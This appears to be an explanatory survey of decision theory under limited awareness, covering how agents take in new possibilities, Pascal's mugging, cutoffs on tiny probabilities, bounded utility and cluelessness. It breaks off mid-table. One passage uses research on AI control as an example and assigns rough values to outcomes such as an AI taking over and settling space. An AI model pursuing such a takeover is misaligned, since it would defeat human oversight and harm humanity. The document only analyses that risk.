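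Mahtani thinks people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. A guest on a first visit would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend of Bob and the landlord would be astonished. That difference must come from what the two guests already believed, and those beliefs could guide how probable each considers the new possibility. Mahtani only sketches how this would work, and sets aside cases involving radically new concepts. The physician hearing of aortic tears for the first time may have few such attitudes to draw on.

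### Attempts to repair the rule

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates the change into two stages that differ from those Steele and Stefánsson reject. The agent first works out how its old possibilities correspond to its new ones, disturbing its earlier reasoning as little as possible. It then assigns probabilities, keeping the ratios between the possibilities it has matched. The onlooker's 50% for "lion" came from the coin having two sides, so it would be natural to match the old "lion" with the new "tails". The guest was thinking about two particular people, so the old "tenant" would match Bob. This handles Mahtani's two examples well, but it's less clear how it would help with the surprise party, because "They are having an affair" seems to mean the same thing before and after, yet its probability relative to friendship still changes.

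On De Canson's refinement view, orthodox Bayesianism needs no new rule, because becoming aware of a possibility means drawing a distinction within something the agent already believed. The physician could have started with indigestion at 0.45, a strained muscle at 0.30 and "something else" at 0.25. When she hears about tears, she splits the 0.25, perhaps into 0.20 for a tear and 0.05 for anything else. Her other probabilities don't change, and she updates on any later evidence with Bayes' rule.

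This treats all cases of awareness growth alike and avoids the problem of a zero prior. But the physician still has to choose the 0.25 and decide how to split it. In the surprise party example, an orthodox Bayesian could say, perhaps correctly, that an ideally rational person would have allowed for innocent reasons for secrecy all along, but this is little help to a bounded agent that had not thought of them.

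Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, considers an agent that doubts its own probabilities. Suppose it is 90% confident that two hypotheses are equally probable and 10% confident that the first is twice as probable as the second. It acts on the view it trusts most, so it treats the hypotheses as equally probable. It then becomes aware of a new distinction. There may be ten ways to extend the equal-probability view to cover this distinction, each with 9% of the agent's confidence, and only one way to extend the other view, which keeps its 10%. The agent then switches to treating the first hypothesis as twice as probable as the second. Each extension obeys reverse Bayesianism, but to an observer the agent seems to have broken the rule.

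Schipper suggests that this may suit experiences that shake a person's whole outlook. But the example depends on the agent acting on a single favourite view. If it averaged over the views, its probability for the first hypothesis would be about 52% both before and after. The example also depends on how finely the agent divides the extensions, a weakness it shares with Occam's window.

No replacement for the rule is generally accepted. Pettigrew (2022) concludes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* that there are far fewer constraints on how people respond to new possibilities than on how they respond to new evidence.

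### Expecting to be surprised

An agent can predict that it will think of a new possibility, but not which one, since predicting it would mean having thought of it already. Steele and Stefánsson argue in their book that people learn to recognise the situations in which they are likely to have missed something important.

In one of their examples, a conservationist in Australia wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or keep digging it up by hand. She wonders whether the moth will eat the cactus, but it doesn't occur to her that the moth might become a pest itself and eat native plants.

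She could still allow for a surprise. Suppose that, on the outcomes she has considered, releasing the moth is worth 90 points. Digging for another year is worth 80, and she can release the moth afterwards. If releasing it turns out to be disastrous for some unforeseen reason, it is worth 0 and digging is worth 70. The two actions are equally good when the probability s of such a surprise satisfies

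90 × (1 − s) = 80 × (1 − s) + 70 × s

which gives s = 1/8. If she thinks there is more than a 12.5% chance of a disaster she hasn't foreseen, she should keep digging, even though she can't say what the disaster would be.

Her best guide to s is how often similar releases have gone wrong for reasons nobody anticipated. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin likewise use an agent's past experience of limited awareness to set the probability of a catch-all. The real moth, released in the 1920s, destroyed the cactus without causing such a disaster, but Steele and Stefánsson note that some other introductions in Australia ended badly.

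An option that leaves later choices open also lets an agent benefit from good surprises. If the conservationist learns that the moth is even safer than she thought, she can release it next year. But delay doesn't always keep options open. If the cactus is about to spread too far for any moth to control, another year of digging could be the irreversible choice. A new option is also unlikely to have a track record. Even supporters of solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by reducing the sunlight it absorbs, admit that current science can't predict the consequences of using it worldwide.

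### Drawing new theories from an implicit belief

An agent can also keep producing new hypotheses while it acts. Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter described an agent of this kind in 2013. Its belief about all possible theories is implicit in a process that generates some theories more readily than others. The agent acts on a small set of explicit theories drawn from this process, and the set changes as it draws more. If 2% of draws would produce the theory that a patient has a torn aorta, that theory in effect has a prior of 2%, rather than zero, before the agent has considered it.

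Sunehag and Hutter also asked what an ideal sampling process would be like. It must be able to produce the true theory, and do so reasonably often. If each draw has a 2% chance of producing it, the agent has a 64% chance of having found the theory after 50 draws and a 95% chance after 150.

Drawing hypotheses in a way that takes account of the evidence also helps. Suppose the food inspector's process initially produces contaminated strips in 1% of draws, and clean and dirty kitchens equally often in the rest. If the process ignored her five positive tests, she would probably need dozens of draws to think of contamination. If it drew theories in proportion to their posterior probabilities, 98% of draws would produce it. She can't calculate those probabilities for theories she hasn't thought of, but a search that compares two theories at a time, like the one Dasgupta and colleagues attribute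 to people, could approximate them.

She could also use a process like this to estimate what the catch-all predicts, by drawing theories that aren't on her list and averaging the probabilities they give to five positive tests. But the estimate would cover only theories that the process can produce.

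## May an agent ignore very improbable hypotheses?

An agent that keeps thinking of new hypotheses will soon have more than it can evaluate, and most of them will be very improbable. It could save time by ignoring hypotheses below some probability cutoff. If R, the gap between the best and worst outcomes, is finite, the earlier bound of δ × R means that a low enough cutoff is safe. No cutoff is low enough if R has no limit. For example, a one in a trillion chance of losing 10^15 points lowers an action's expected value by 1,000 points.

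### A stranger with a vast promise

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people unless he gets it. The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God, but the stakes in the mugging are finite.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The wallet's contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that this will happen, so the promise is worth 100 happy days in expectation, and he hands over the wallet.

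Finding bigger promises less believable protects Pascal only if the probability he assigns them falls at least as fast as the promises grow. If a promise 1,000 times as large is only 100 times less likely to be true, its expected value is ten times higher.

Yudkowsky argues that under Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis's probability can't fall fast enough to offset its growing stakes. Solomonoff induction gives a hypothesis a higher prior if a shorter computer program can describe it, and short programs can describe enormous numbers. In up-arrow notation, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes. Each extra arrow makes the description only slightly longer, so it lowers the prior by a modest factor while increasing the stakes by a vastly larger one.

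Yudkowsky considers giving lower priors to hypotheses that take more computation to simulate. This would let an agent ignore the mugger's claim, but it would also favour the hypothesis that distant galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation to simulate than real galaxies.

Some readers replied that the stranger might equally well kill the people because he *was* paid, so the two possibilities cancel out. They cancel only if their probabilities are exactly equal. Otherwise, the agent has to multiply the difference in probability by the number of lives, and the result may still outweigh everything else it cares about.

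### When the sum has no answer

The problem is worse for an agent that considers every computable hypothesis, because its expected values may not exist. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proves this for an agent that enters whole numbers into an unknown environment and gets whole numbers back. The agent has tried a finite number of inputs. The theorem has three conditions:

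1. The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far. (A function is computable if a program can work out its output for every input.)
2. Each of these hypotheses has a probability above zero, and a program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the hypothesis's description.
3. Some unbounded computable function of the output never exceeds the output's utility in absolute value.

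The expected utility of any untried input is then undefined, because the sum over hypotheses never settles on a finite number, however many the agent includes.

The proof uses the largest output that any of the first x programs produces. As x increases, this maximum repeatedly overtakes every computable function. The probabilities can't shrink that quickly, because they have computable lower bounds. So infinitely many hypotheses have a utility of at least 1 divided by their probability, and each changes the expected-utility sum by at least 1. De Blanc concludes that expected utilities converge for a computable utility function if and only if the function is bounded.

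*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and cares about everything it will ever perceive. If a program can find perceptions with guaranteed utility above any chosen level, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or plus infinity. If it can also find perceptions with utility below any chosen level, expected utility is always undefined. The agent could avoid this by considering fewer hypotheses, by using a suitable uncomputable utility function, or by caring about something other than its own perceptions, which the theorem doesn't cover. De Blanc thinks the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function.

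A bounded agent considers only a finite number of hypotheses, so it never has to compute the infinite sum. But under de Blanc's conditions, the expected utility it calculates depends on where it stops, and considering more hypotheses can always change the result by a large amount.

### The case for a cutoff

In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. He was trying to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play what became known as the St Petersburg game. The player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2^n if this takes n tosses. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to its expected value (a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, and so on), so the total is infinite.

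In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) defends Bernoulli's proposal, arguing that people who always maximise expected utility can, with high probability, needlessly end up "poor and on death's door". Nicholas Smith (2014) argues for the weaker view that people may, but need not, ignore very small probabilities.

A common argument for maximising expected value is that it almost always works best in the long run. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) gives a counterexample. Every fifty years, Satan offers humanity a toss of a coin that is extremely unlikely to land heads. Tails would mean fifty years of agony for everyone, but heads would create so many happy planets that accepting always has the higher expected value. Even over 20 million tosses, heads would almost certainly never come up, so humanity would suffer for a billion years and get nothing in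 return.

Supporters of a cutoff have disagreed about where to put it. Kosonen gives three proposals, and each implies a different price for the St Petersburg game:

| Proposed by | Cutoff | Basis for the cutoff | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day | $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | How much a man's chance of dying within a day rises between the ages of 37 and 47 | $17 |
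| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Tossing 50 tails in a row | $50 |

All three values are reasonable prices. All three cutoffs would also protect Pascal, who put the mugger's chance of delivering at 1 in 10 quadrillion. If he had put it at 1 in 1 quadrillion, though, Monton's cutoff would not have stopped him from paying. Monton thinks people can reasonably set different cutoffs. But Kosonen points out that, whatever the cutoff, someone with unbounded utilities will give up any sure thing for a large enough prize whose probability is just above it.

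### Splitting risks and adding them up

As with Occam's window, the effect of a cutoff depends on how finely an agent divides the possibilities. Suppose a bridge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing this year, and an engineer ignores anything less likely than 1 in 100,000. She should take the collapse seriously. But if she divides it into 100 equally likely cases, according to which bolt fails first, each has a probability of 1 in a million, and she will ignore them all.

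An agent that ignores every outcome less probable than some cutoff may end up ignoring all of them. Pruss (2022) gives the example of a lottery that picks a whole number at random between −1 and some very large number, and pays that many dollars. The lottery is clearly worth playing, but each outcome's probability is below the cutoff. The agent could instead discard outcomes only until their total probability reaches the cutoff, but Pruss objects that the theory doesn't determine which to discard first.

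Kosonen considers grouping outcomes that are equally good. The hundred ways for the bridge to collapse would then count as one outcome if they were equally bad. Grouping doesn't help if every outcome differs slightly in value, as when a dart can land on any point of a board and each point has a different prize.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a better version called tail discounting. The agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best, then ignores a small probability at each end except to break ties. The hundred collapses are next to each other in the ranking, so their probabilities add up to 1 in 10,000 and the engineer can't ignore all of them.

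An agent that ignores small risks completely will sometimes be indifferent between two options when one is plainly better. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, imagine two playground paints that are identical except that one could, very rarely, cause cancer in children with an unusual condition. An agent that ignores this risk must rate the paints equally good. If it used the ignored risk to break ties, it would choose the safe paint. But if the safe paint cost a penny more, there would be no tie, and the agent would choose the risky one.

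Small risks to different people can also add up. Suppose a chemical has a one in a million chance of killing each person exposed to it, and a regulator ignores any probability below 1 in 10,000. In a village of ten people, the chance of a death is about 1 in 100,000, so the regulator approves the chemical there. If the regulator reasons the same way about a million such villages, about ten people will die, and the chance that nobody dies is less than 1 in 20,000.

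The regulator could avoid this by applying the cutoff to the whole population. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that the regulator would then have to consider everyone the chemical will ever affect, along with all the other chemicals that regulators may approve. No bounded agent can do that, and the objection is serious because the cutoff was supposed to save effort. Aven and Seif have defended such cutoffs as useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren respond to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022).

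Any exact cutoff also seems arbitrary. Martin Peterson asked why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of one in a million but not a risk of 1.00001 in a million. Peterson proposes a vague limit, with some risks clearly below it and others clearly above. Lundgren and Stefánsson object that the limit would also have to depend on the number of people at risk. Peterson considered a one in a trillion chance of death negligible, but if 10^20 people each faced that chance, about 100 million of them would be expected to die.

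Others have looked for a less arbitrary basis for ignoring possibilities. An online essay, *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), argues that some probabilities are so small that they violate an implicit assumption of expected utility theory, but describes its own cutoff as still somewhat arbitrary. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith proposes ignoring possibilities that are sufficiently abnormal instead of sufficiently improbable. Winning a fair lottery, for example, is improbable but not abnormal, since some ticket has to win. Lundgren and Stefánsson give three arguments against this version in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023), and Smith replies in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

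### Paying to give up an option

Kosonen's main objection is that someone can use a money pump to exploit an agent that ignores small probabilities. A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, a money pump shows that a preference is irrational only if the agent knew in advance which choices it would face.

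Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 and values money in proportion to its amount. It has a raffle ticket with a 1 in 5,000 chance of winning $1,000. If the ticket wins, the agent can swap the $1,000 for a 1 in 4 chance of $1 million. Before the draw, someone offers, for 10 cents, to replace the ticket with one that has the same chance of winning $1,000 but no option to swap.

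The agent knows that it would make the swap if it won. Keeping its ticket therefore gives it a 1 in 20,000 chance of $1 million, which it ignores. The other ticket gives it a 1 in 5,000 chance of $1,000, which it values at 20 cents, so it pays the 10 cents. It could have had the same chance of $1,000 for nothing by keeping its ticket and declining the swap.

This happens because combining one gamble with another can push a probability below the cutoff. Tail discounting has the same weakness.

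Kosonen considers several repairs. A myopic agent makes each choice without considering what it will do later, so it keeps the first ticket. But it is vulnerable to the same offers in reverse. If it starts with a 1 in 20,000 chance of $1 million, it will pay to exchange this for a 1 in 5,000 chance of $1,000. If it wins, it will pay again to swap the $1,000 for a one in four chance of $1 million. Together, the two trades give it the same 1 in 20,000 chance of $1 million that it started with, less what it paid to make them.

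A resolute agent makes a plan and sticks to it. It could plan to keep the $1,000, which would make the first ticket worth holding. Kosonen argues that resoluteness has unacceptable results when a gamble can end very badly. Suppose an agent whose ticket wins can accept a dollar in exchange for a one in four chance of death. Before the draw, the overall chance of death is 1 in 20,000, so the agent ignores it and plans to take the dollar. If the ticket wins, a resolute agent will still take the dollar, despite the one in four chance of death.

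Kosonen concludes that none of the standard repairs works. She adds that agents who maximise expected utility with no bound on utility have a similar problem, because they will accept gambles that come arbitrarily close to a sure loss. The argument appears in the journal article *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen, 2024).

### Limiting how much anything can matter

The other way to resist the mugger is to limit how much any outcome can be worth. If nothing can be worth more than a trillion happy days to Pascal, then an offer with a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of success is worth at most 1/10,000 of a happy day, and he should keep his wallet. A limit also makes de Blanc's sums converge and makes R finite in the bound on omitted hypotheses.

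*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* reports that Robert Aumann argued for a limit on utility because, without one, some prize would be so good that people should give up a long and happy life for a tiny chance of it. Kosonen also notes that the standard axioms for expected utility imply a bounded utility function, so bounded utility is the orthodox view among decision theorists.

Beckstead and Thomas show the danger of always accepting a slightly lower probability of a much larger reward. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%, then for one for 100 years that works with a probability of 99.9% of that, and so on. Each trade seems excellent, since it multiplies the reward by ten and barely increases the risk. But after 50,000 trades, he has less than one chance in 10^21 of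 getting any more life.

Any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must therefore have one of three unattractive features:

- A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large finite reward.
- A *timid* theory sometimes permits refusing an arbitrarily large increase in a reward to avoid a tiny decrease in its probability.
- A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

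Maximising expected value is reckless if value is unbounded and timid if it is bounded. As an example of timidity, suppose no life can be worth more than 1,000 points, and a man has a ticket that may win him a life worth 999.5. He can swap it for a ticket that offers a longer life but is only 99.9% as likely to win. Even if the longer life is worth the full 1,000 points, the swap lowers his expected value, because 99.9% of 1,000 is 999, which is less than 999.5. If he maximises expected value, he should therefore refuse the new ticket, whether it offers ten times as many years or a trillion times as many.

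Timidity has stranger results than refusing that trade, which may seem sensible. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a coin. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and one more second of misery on tails. If the value of ten billion happy years is close enough to the limit, the first bet is better under timidity.

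A limit on how bad things can be is even harder to accept. In another of their examples, which Kosonen retells, a coin toss creates a large number of unhappy lives on heads and gives somebody a lollipop on tails. If that many unhappy lives is already close to the limit of badness, it could be worth creating vastly more of them on heads to give out a second lollipop on tails.

An agent whose values are bounded can still focus on improbable hypotheses. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was wonderful too. Suppose the world is worth 999.9 points out of 1,000 if they are right. Helping everyone alive can then add at most 0.1 points. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the historians are wrong and the world is worth only 500 points. A policy that would help a few people only in that case might add 20 points, or 0.2 in expectation. The agent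 should choose that policy, even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

Recklessness has its own difficulties. If utility is unbounded, a St Petersburg game with prizes in utility is better than any prize it could give, so a player who had just won would always want to give up the winnings to play again. Beckstead and Thomas also show, on weak assumptions, that a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that nobody can fully satisfy the intuition against chasing tiny chances of vast rewards.

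The choice between these theories hardly matters for the doctor. One patient's life is at stake, so R is finite, and she can use the earlier bound to limit the total probability she ignores. The limit should be lower when more is at stake, so no single limit could suit both a doctor and a regulator.

### Hypotheses that somebody else supplies

Participants in online debates about Pascal's mugging have raised a further problem, which affects only agents that can't consider every hypothesis. When another person supplies a hypothesis, that person has chosen it, so it isn't a random one.

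Suppose there are a million far-fetched claims, each with a probability of one in a billion. Half imply that paying a certain stranger would gain the agent 10 billion points, and half imply that it would lose the agent 10 billion. Each claim changes the expected value of paying by 10 points, up or down, and together they sum to zero. An agent that considered them all would ignore the stranger. But if a bounded agent has considered none of them, each favourable claim the stranger describes would raise the agent's expected value of paying by 10 points.

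The same thing can happen in a clinic. A drug company representative might tell a doctor about a rare disease that the company's drug prevents, without mentioning an equally rare and serious side effect. Even if everything the representative says is true and the doctor gives the disease the right probability, she will still overvalue the drug.

One reply is that an agent should treat hearing a claim as evidence and weigh it by Bayes' rule, rather than just adding the claim to its list of hypotheses. A swindler would make the claim whether or not it was true, so hearing it may not make it any more probable. Bostrom's mugger argues that his word must be at least slight evidence for his claim, but it could be evidence against it if liars are especially likely to make such promises.

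This is correct, but it doesn't solve the problem. The table shows how one favourable claim affects the expected value of paying, depending on how much more likely the stranger is to make the claim if it is true:

| Likelihood of the stranger making the claim if true, compared with if false | Expected value for an agent that considers all million claims | Expected value for an agent that considers only this one |
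|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | −5 | +5 |
| Equally likely | 0 | +10 |
| Twice as likely | +10 | +20 |

The bounded agent overvalues paying by 10 points in every row. Weighing the stranger's testimony corrects the probability the agent gives to the claim it has heard, but the agent still doesn't consider claims that nobody has mentioned to it. In the first row, the stranger's words are evidence against the claim, yet hearing them still leads the agent to pay.

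Another reply is that anyone can fall for one-sided arguments, not just agents that use Bayes' rule. That is true, but such an agent may be easier to exploit than a person who dismisses the stranger, because it has to take every number seriously. It could protect itself with a probability cutoff or a limit on value. In this example, a cutoff of one in a million would lead it to ignore all the claims, which is the right answer. But it still has to choose a cutoff high enough that the stranger can't exploit it and low enough that people can still warn it of real dangers.

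The agent can also look for claims that the stranger left out. If it asks what would make paying a mistake, and thinks of an equally probable claim with the opposite stakes, the two cancel. This takes more work than ignoring the stranger, and the agent may not find the right counterpart. But it lets the agent learn from other people, as it sometimes must. The physician who had never heard of aortic tears also learned of them from somebody else, and she would have been wrong to assume that an equally serious opposing possibility cancelled them out.

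## Can expected value guide a choice whose effects are mostly unforeseen?

A doctor can judge her choice by what happens to one patient over a few weeks, but a donor may care about everything a gift will cause, for anyone, at any time. Paying for bed nets in a region with malaria will save some children. It will also affect who has children later, how fast economies grow, how much meat people eat and perhaps which technologies exist in a thousand years. The donor can predict very little beyond the lives saved.

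The earlier bound on omitted hypotheses doesn't help, because the possibilities the donor hasn't considered may have most of the probability.

### When unknown effects cancel out

In 2016, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished simple from complex cluelessness about unforeseen effects. Cluelessness is simple when the unknown effects are symmetrical. A driver who stops for a pedestrian may delay other people by a few seconds and so change which children they conceive. One of those children could become a tyrant, but driving on is just as likely to produce a tyrant, so the driver can ignore the possibility.

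Cluelessness is complex when there are reasons to think that one action's unforeseen effects would tend to be much better than another's, reasons to think they would tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Giving out bed nets may be an example. Healthier people might build more stable societies, but they might also speed up economic growth, which might bring dangerous technologies sooner. These two reasons need not be equally strong.

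In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020), Andreas Mogensen argues that a plausible decision rule conflicts with many of the priorities recommended by effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The rule, called maximality, applies to agents who represent their uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of just one. It lets them choose any action unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every distribution in the set.

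### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, summarises a related argument that he developed in a series of essays in 2025. It concerns preferences based on an impartial comparison of consequences, and has three premises:

1. **Normative:** To justify such a preference for A over B, people must expect that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
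2. **Conceptual:** If people's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no grounds for expecting their idealised selves to favour A, to favour B or to rate them equally.
3. **Empirical:** People's understanding is that coarse for any pair of actions, at least because of unawareness.

DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on these grounds, so people should suspend judgment about which action is impartially better. They can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion.

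In this argument, unawareness extends to hypotheses people have thought of only vaguely. For example, "humans settle other planets" covers an enormous number of futures, some wonderful and some terrible, and nobody can picture more than a few of them.

Past mistakes partly support the empirical premise. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. Such people might have tried to spread Christianity by force, without considering the benefits of science. More recently, people who warned about the dangers of advanced AI may have encouraged others to found companies to build it.

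The effects people think of may also be a biased sample of all the effects. Suppose a donor has thought of seven effects that favour a gift and three that count against it. If both kinds come to mind equally easily, about 70% of all the gift's effects are favourable. If favourable effects are twice as likely to come to mind, the figure is 54%, and if they are three times as likely, it is 44%. The donor has no record showing which of these assumptions is right.

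### Expected values as intervals

DiGiovanni thinks any single number would be arbitrary here, so an action's expected value should be an interval. His version, called unawareness-inclusive expected value, works like this:

1. List the hypotheses the agent has thought of, and add a catch-all.
2. Divide each one into rough descriptions of more specific futures, and give each description a value.
3. Take every probability distribution over these descriptions that is consistent with the agent's evidence and principles.
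4. Calculate the action's expected value under each distribution.

One action is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution. This can be true even when the ranges of their expected values overlap. If A's expected value ranges from 1 to 9 points and B's from 0 to 8, A is still better if its expected value is 1 point higher than B's under each distribution. The actions are incomparable if A's expected value is higher under some distributions and B's is higher under others.

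Two actions can be incomparable without being equally good. If they were exactly equal, a small extra benefit to either would make it better than the other. But if A's lead over B could be anything from −10 to +6, an extra point for A changes the range to −9 to +7, and neither action is clearly better.

DiGiovanni applies the method to research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have harmful goals. He sorts the long-term future into four outcomes, then guesses how the research would change the probability of each and how good each would be. Two of his sets of guesses are:

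| Outcome | Change in probability | Value, first guess | Value, second guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and settles space | −2 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans settle space | +1 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans settle space | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| **Effect on expected value** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

The two guesses differ only in the value of a future shaped by benevolent humans. With the other numbers fixed, the research does good if that value is above 1.42 and harm if it is below. DiGiovanni allows any value from 0.2 to 2.

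The research could also raise the chance of an AI takeover, perhaps by making companies complacent. In another pair of guesses, the values stay the same, but the research raises that chance by half a percentage point instead of lowering it by the same amount. The extra probability comes from "anything else", and the overall effect falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045.

The example shows how the method can produce incomparability, but its ranges are admittedly wild guesses. If the value of the benevolent future ranged only from 1.5 to 2, the research would be good under every distribution that kept the table's other numbers. Greaves and MacAskill think the reasonable range of estimates for work on AI risk is narrow enough to support doing it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how wide the ranges should be.

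### Can people estimate what they are missing?

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement, held a competition for critiques of the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it received 76 essays. The judges awarded three main prizes but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000, and their views did not change significantly. Their verdict was not independent, because two of the three judges were DiGiovanni and Mogensen.

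Some replies to the argument deny the empirical premise. MacAskill suggests that unpredictable harms and benefits cancel out, so people can base their decisions on the effects they can estimate. DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new harm should change what people believe about the effects they haven't discovered, so the harms and benefits no longer cancel out. He thinks it is unclear how large the change should be, or even in which direction. But a Bayesian with precise probabilities could accept this reasoning and adopt a new number. DiGiovanni's reply therefore also needs the conceptual premise that any such number would be arbitrary.

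Another objection, to the conceptual premise, is that expert forecasters do better than chance on hard political questions, so people's best guesses about the long-term future may too. DiGiovanni answers that success with familiar problems is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. Nobody has ever checked a forecast of an action's total effects, as people can check a forecast about next year's election. Even if best guesses contain some information, it may, like the extra point for A, be too little to settle the choice.

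If weak guesses can't justify a preference, it is hard to see how people can justify ordinary decisions, which also have unforeseen effects. DiGiovanni says best guesses become untrustworthy when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. People know roughly how a sandwich will affect them and have eaten many without disaster, but they have neither kind of evidence about the distant future.

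Critics have looked for this line by starting with an easy choice and gradually making it more realistic. If human extinction would be bad, nobody should press a button that is certain to cause it. The case for stopping a powerful AI from trying to kill everyone is slightly less clear, because people who survived a failed attempt might take better precautions. The case for stopping a nuclear attack is less clear still, because more people would probably survive. Persuading a government to spend more on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons could also provoke its rivals or draw attention away from greater dangers.

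There can be clear cases on either side of a vague line, so vagueness doesn't show that the distinction is useless. But DiGiovanni's conclusion covers every real choice, so all of them have to fall on the same side, and a single realistic exception would refute it. DiGiovanni says only that people are "probably" clueless about every pair of actions at present.

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, instead treats a new argument as the result of a computation that a bounded reasoner had not yet performed, because when an argument about animals changed West's estimates, West already knew the relevant facts but had not put them together. This account fits the tired doctor well, but not the physician who had never heard of aortic tears, because she lacked the facts.

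### Other ways to compare intervals

Even if the intervals are wide, some choices may be justified. Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, won first prize for an essay that challenges the normative premise and also argues that DiGiovanni's conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose an agent has three actions and considers two probability distributions:

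| Action | Expected value, distribution 1 | Expected value, distribution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 5 | 5 |

Tossing a coin between A and B is better than C under both distributions, even though neither A nor B alone is. The agent is therefore justified in preferring the coin toss to C, so at least one impartial preference is justified. Thornley recommends ruling out actions like C, which are not best under any distribution, and choosing an action that is uniquely best under at least one distribution.

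This shows that some pairs of options can be compared even when the intervals are wide, but it helps less with choosing between A and B. Jesse Clifton, the third judge, objects that an action can be best under one distribution and terrible under another. Actions like C may also be hard to find in practice. Thornley proposed testing an action against similar ones on either side of it, but conceded in the comments that this test doesn't work.

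Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects to the maximality rule because a single probability distribution can make two actions incomparable, even if the same action is better under a thousand others. He proposes degrees of preference instead. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of the two actions' value intervals by the sum of their half-widths. If A is worth between −2 and 10 and B between −3 and 3, the midpoints are 4 and 0 and the half-widths are 6 and 3, so the score is 4/9, or about 0.44, in favour of A.

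This rule gives an answer more often, but the answer depends on where the intervals end. If A could be as bad as −12, its midpoint would be −1 and the score would be −0.07, slightly favouring B. Clifton doubts that people can locate the ends of their intervals well enough to use such a rule.

Other critics argue that precise probabilities lead to better decisions in practice. *The Learning Trap* (2026) supports this with simulations that compare a precise Bayesian agent with an imprecise one. Part of the argument is that an agent with enough time can explore unfamiliar options, think of new possibilities and eventually do better than one that stays with what it knows. DiGiovanni accepts this for some lengths of time, but replies that nobody knows how much time is available, or whether exploration would do serious harm before it helped.

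### Setting aside the effects nobody can judge

Some entrants thought the normative premise demanded too much, because a weak chess player can have good reasons to move a knight towards the centre without knowing what a grandmaster would do. But the premise requires only grounds for an expectation about what the idealised self would choose, not knowledge of it. The chess player has such grounds because centralising knights has helped to win many games, whereas the donor has no comparable record of gifts and their total effects.

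A more radical way to reject the premise is to stop requiring a comparison of total effects. Kokko (2026), in *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, suggests deciding by the consequences people can have some idea about and leaving out those beyond a "cluelessness horizon". DiGiovanni replies that people do have information about many distant effects, even if it is conflicting, and that leaving those effects out would mean ignoring evidence.

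In 2025, Sylvester Kollin and colleagues developed a more formal version of this idea, called bracketing. A bracketing agent sets aside the effects it is clueless about and chooses based on the rest. It assumes only that the effects it sets aside give it no reason to choose either option, not that they cancel out.

The result depends on how the agent groups the effects. Suppose that choosing A over B will slightly harm Ann. It will also help either Ben or Cai and harm the other, and the agent has no idea which of them it will help:

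| Person | Effect of choosing A if it helps Ben | Effect of choosing A if it helps Cai |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 | −1 |
| Ben | +12 | −8 |
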